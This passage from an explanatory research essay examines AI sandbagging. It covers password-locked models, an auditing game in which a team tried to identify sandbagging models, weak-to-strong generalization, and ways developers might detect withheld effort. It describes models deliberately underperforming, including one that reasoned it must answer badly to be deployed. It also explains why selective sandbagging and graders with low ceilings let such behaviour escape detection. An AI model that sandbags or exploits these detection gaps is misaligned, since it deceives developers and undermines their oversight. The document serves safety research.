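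*R* also depends on the grader, because training can't reward good work that the grader fails to recognise. Suppose each correction leads the model to reveal two more pieces of good work. On programming tasks with thorough tests, training rewards both, so *R* is 2 and the reaction grows. If a grader of research ideas recognises only one good idea in four, *R* is 0.5 and the reaction soon dies out. A chain reaction among research ideas would therefore continue only if corrections on gradable tasks kept restarting it, so it still matters whether those corrections change the general decision.

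Redwood Research acknowledges that it has little evidence for the chain reaction. Its main evidence comes from the password-locked models, where demonstrations on one kind of problem unlocked performance on others. But RL needed a reasonable number of samples to unlock the models, rather than very few, which Redwood Research counts as some evidence against a rapid reaction.

Greenblatt and colleagues looked for the reaction more directly in two other experiments. In one, they fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations of middling quality. If this weakened sandbagging in general, the models should have briefly done better than they would after long training on the same demonstrations. This happened only in mathematics, with one source of demonstrations, and the effect was small. In the other, they fine-tuned models on a few middling demonstrations and then used RL. This worked best when they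 stopped fine-tuning earlier than the models' scores suggested. Possibly the first few demonstrations disturb the lock, while later ones mostly teach the model to perform at a middling level.

Redwood Research also doubts that these models understood they were sandbagging. It proposes taking models that do understand their situation, training them to reliably avoid a certain kind of action, then training them on a few examples of that action and measuring what else changes.

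### The auditing game

The contest that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, with researchers from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, is a clearer test of carry-over. One team built two models that sandbagged and three honest ones. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. Both sandbagging models were password-locked. One underperformed on almost every test, and the other only on exercises in which a model uses software tools to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text.

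In the first phase, the second team could read the models' work, try different prompts and examine their internal activations, but could not train them. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected the selective model and all three honest ones, and said it was confident that only the broadly sandbagging model was fit for deployment.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned the suspect model on a single correct demonstration and measured how performance changed on the rest of the test.

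This fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models when the demonstration came from a test on which they were sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed that result only afterwards. The team correctly identified the broad model because it improved so much on so many tests.

Training the broad model on a demonstration of a difficult science question improved its score on the hacking exercises by 17% and its score at noughts and crosses by 41%. The selective model hardly improved on the hacking exercises, whichever other test the demonstration came from. For example, a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7% but did not raise its score on the hacking exercises.

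The failed carry-over also misled the team. In the first phase, the team correctly suspected the selective model, but when training on reasoning and programming didn't change the hacking score, the team took this as a sign of honesty and withdrew the accusation. It also cleared one honest model, and finished with two correct classifications out of five.

Honest models caused the opposite problem, because training often improved them too. One programming demonstration raised the reasoning score of the team's small trusted comparison model by ten percentage points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. One honest model under suspicion gained ten points on science questions, and the team continued to accuse it. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after training, but only because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could copy the winning game.

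Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, since a developer who only wants good work doesn't mind if honest models improve too. That is sensible advice for tests with correct answers, the only kind used in the game. But a developer who wants better research ideas has no correct demonstration to train on, and would have to rely on the kind of carry-over that failed for the selective model.

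### Why carry-over worked for some models and not others

The failure seems surprising because, in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked a model's abilities in most areas of a subject by training it on one of them.

| Password-locked model | Where it underperformed | Where it received demonstrations | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, one password | Every area of a subject | One area | Full recovery in mathematics, usually nearly full on multiple-choice questions |
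| 2024, a different password for each area | Every area, though less strongly | One area | About as good as with one password |
| 2024, locked on two subjects | Programming and mathematics | One subject | Strong recovery in the other |
| 2025, broad | Nearly every test | One test | Large gains, except after training on noughts and crosses |
| 2025, selective | Hacking exercises only | Other tests | Almost none |

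The most likely explanation is that effort carries over only when the model was sandbagging on the training tasks. In every row except the last, the demonstrations showed better work than the model had been producing, so learning to imitate them worked against the lock. The selective model was already putting real effort into reasoning and programming. Demonstrations of those tasks could improve its skill or formatting, but imitating them did not require changing whatever made it fail at hacking.

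How the researchers built the models probably matters too. The broad model learned to underperform on school mathematics problems and ordinary text, and then underperformed on tests it had never trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues saw the same spread in models they locked on every area but one, which usually underperformed in the remaining area too. A model that learns one rule for all tasks can lose it on all of them at once. The selective model learned its rule only from imitation hacking exercises.

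The number of demonstrations is a weaker explanation. Greenblatt and colleagues used 512 in their main comparison and Taylor and colleagues used one, but carry-over in the 2024 models was also strong with only a few demonstrations.

In one earlier result, training gpt-oss-20b on other tasks restored much of its performance at Olympiad mathematics, which seems to contradict this account. But that training probably worked by weakening the model's obedience to its system prompt, so the result is poor evidence about a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Among the locked models of Jang and colleagues, those that resisted RL only where the cue appeared behaved more like the selective model.

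If this explanation is right, carry-over is most likely in the models that need it least, those that sandbag on everything, because the developer can find plenty to correct. If a model holds back only on research ideas and does excellent work on every task people can check, the developer has nothing to correct, and the model looks like an honest one with ordinary taste in research.

The developer can make such selective sandbagging harder by choosing training tasks that closely resemble the work nobody can grade. Past research questions are good candidates if their answers are withheld from the model. If the model can't tell them from open questions, it has to sandbag on both or on neither. A model can easily tell programming tests from open questions, so training on those tests leaves it able to sandbag selectively.

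### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers have also studied whether a strong model can learn to do better than the people or models that teach it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up an experiment at OpenAI in which a small model stood in for human teachers. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

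gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 90 with correct answers, a student that reaches 75 has recovered half the gap.

The student can surpass its teacher because it has often learned much of the task before the training begins. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do. The teacher's correct labels fit what the student has already learned better than the mistaken ones do, so the student may not learn all of the mistakes.

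| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% with teachers closer to the student | Using models of intermediate size as a series of teachers helped substantially |
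| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training first on the conversations without ratings added about 10–20% |

The last task is the closest to judging open-ended work, and it had the worst results. If the same share applied to the running example, a model trained on 60-point work would reach about 63 instead of 90. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback might work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

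Later work has improved the techniques on narrow tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested text classification on data unlike the training data. Plain training recovered 11% of the gap for a pair of Llama models and 30% for a pair of Qwen models, while a method with three weak teachers recovered 75% and 86%. But the gap was small. For the Llama pair, the teacher was right 68.2% of the time and the best possible student 72.2%, so the new method gained about three percentage points over the teacher. Another method with three teachers left the student less accurate than the weak model.

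In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reported a much larger gain. Two human researchers spent a week improving known methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Agents running Claude then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic says in its technical report that the main difficulty is now finding measures that agents can improve on without overfitting to quirks of the particular test. Computing the share of the gap recovered requires a set of correct answers, so this measure doesn't exist for research ideas.

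Another concern is the gap between teacher and student, since human teachers fall further behind models as the models improve. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the teacher and student models were closer in size, which agrees with the chess results.

### What changes if the student intends to underperform

All of these experiments used students with no motive to hold back. They rely on the student departing from its teacher's labels because its own knowledge is better. A model that intends to underperform can instead use that knowledge to predict exactly what its teacher would write.

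Burns and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may learn to reproduce human-level work, mistakes included, even without intending to. The large models in their study were, if anything, worse than the smaller ones at copying their weak teachers' mistakes, so results with future models may be less favorable. They also pointed out that the models' original training data probably included questions similar to those in the study, but would not include examples of superhuman research.

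The paper's best method for the language questions rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they disagree with the teacher's labels. This helps if the confident answer is the student's honest view, but it strengthens sandbagging if the student is confidently giving a deliberately mediocre answer.

Redwood Research considers it dangerous to rely on weak-to-strong generalisation for a scheming model. The password-locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers often stayed far below their own ability, which supports this caution. Weak-to-strong methods are more useful against ordinary underperformance, where a model has the ability and doesn't resist the training.

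### Whether a misaligned model would sandbag at all

Carry-over might also come from a model's ordinary training, before anyone tries to correct sandbagging. A schemer that wants to keep its goals has a reason to earn high rewards throughout training. In doing so, it is likely to develop habits that produce good work in familiar situations without much calculation. These habits serve the model's long-term plans during training and conflict with them only later, when the model does real research and would benefit from doing it badly.

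Training doesn't determine whether the model's habit of doing well or its plan to sandbag will prevail, because the model has never been in that situation. But in the most similar situations it has been in, poor work earned low rewards, so the habit might override the plan even if the developer has taken no countermeasures and the model has protected its goals.

Some evidence fits this argument. METR found no unprompted sandbagging, and the commercial models that Jang and colleagues tested could plan to resist training but had little tendency to act on the plan. Models would behave this way if they had a strong habit of doing well, but also if they had no goal worth sandbagging for, which is the simpler explanation for current models.

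Other evidence shows that models abandon the habit fairly easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming, describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Years of progress in training models to answer correctly did not prevent this one from answering incorrectly when that served its stated goal. However, the prompt contained the reason for sandbagging, so the study doesn't show that a model would find such a reason by itself.

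The argument is also weakest for hard research, where a developer would most like to rely on it. A habit can take over on routine tasks, but hard research requires deliberate planning, which gives the model more opportunity to consider its long-term goals. A model that reflects on its own behaviour may also notice that a habit keeps working against those goals and try to get rid of it.

The graders' ability is a further limit. If graders of research ideas could not recognise quality above 60, a model could perfectly follow its habit of earning rewards and still never offer an idea worth 90. The argument gives some reason to expect honest effort on code and experiments, and on research questions that resemble gradable ones, but much less reason to expect it on the best ideas.

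A better test would be to give a model a goal without training it to underperform, and then observe what it does. Taylor and colleagues suggest creating such models by synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe their contents. If these models sandbagged on easy tasks as readily as on hard ones, habits would be offering little protection.

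### How anyone would know that effort is full

Taylor and colleagues could check their results because they knew the passwords. Real sandbagging doesn't involve a password, and there is no true score for research ideas to compare the model's work with. Redwood Research suggests looking instead for three signs, all of which require comparing the model's work under different conditions.

A developer could give a model the same task twice, described once as safety research and once as work on improving a model's capabilities, and compare the results. A request for ways to detect lying, for example, could be presented as part of a project to catch deceptive models or to make a chatbot more accurate. A large difference in quality would be concerning, because the description should hardly matter. It would not prove that the model was deliberately withholding effort, though, since safety research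 has its own conventions, and a model that has read a lot of it may write more cautiously when it sees the label.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret. The model may be making a full effort under both labels or sandbagging under both, or it may have recognised that the project is the same. A grader with a ceiling may also have missed the difference, unless the developer collected very many gradings under each label.

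*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a related test that changes the consequences of doing well instead of the label. The model reads that a set of harmless questions stands in for a test of dangerous abilities, that models with more than ten correct answers will lose the ability to sabotage, and that it already has ten. The researchers count only questions that the same model answered correctly under normal conditions, which gives them a baseline for its ability. Invented training documents strengthen the model's belief in the threat.

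This design can reveal that a model is willing to sandbag, which is valuable to know if the model will do research. It can't show whether the model is sandbagging on a particular task. It also works only if the questions have known answers and the model was honest when it set the baseline.

A second sign is an unexpected dip in scores across model sizes. Larger models in the same family usually do better, so if scores on safety research rise with size and then fall, the largest models may be holding back. A dip can also have innocent causes. The small trusted model in the auditing game won or drew 97% of its games of noughts and crosses, a surprisingly good result compared with much larger models. Burns and colleagues also found that performance on some sets of questions eventually fell as models grew, even when they had correct answers to train on.

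Sandbagging doesn't always cause a dip. If each new model delivers slightly better work than the last while its real ability rises much faster, the curve looks smooth even though the models are withholding more. A grader with a ceiling would hide the problem completely, because scores would level off at 60 whether the models had stopped improving or were hiding their improvement. This comparison is therefore most useful for work with reliable scores, such as the code in a safety project, and for models that began sandbagging abruptly.

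Finally, a developer can compare how much the same countermeasures improve different kinds of research. Suppose safety research improves by eight points and the others by two. The model may have been holding back on safety, but safety research may also have had better demonstrations or more room for improvement. Even honest models in the auditing game, which were hiding nothing, gained ten points from training.

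Equal gains across fields would not rule out sandbagging either, because the model could have been sandbagging equally in every field, or resisting the countermeasures in every field. Redwood Research adds that a model may be less likely to use exploration hacking if it expects developers to notice or to train it away, so the comparison might deter some of it. But for research ideas, the developer can only measure gains that the grader recognises. If training raised the quality of the model's ideas from 60 to 90 and the grader had a strict ceiling at 60, the measured gain would be zero, and the developer might abandon a countermeasure that had worked.
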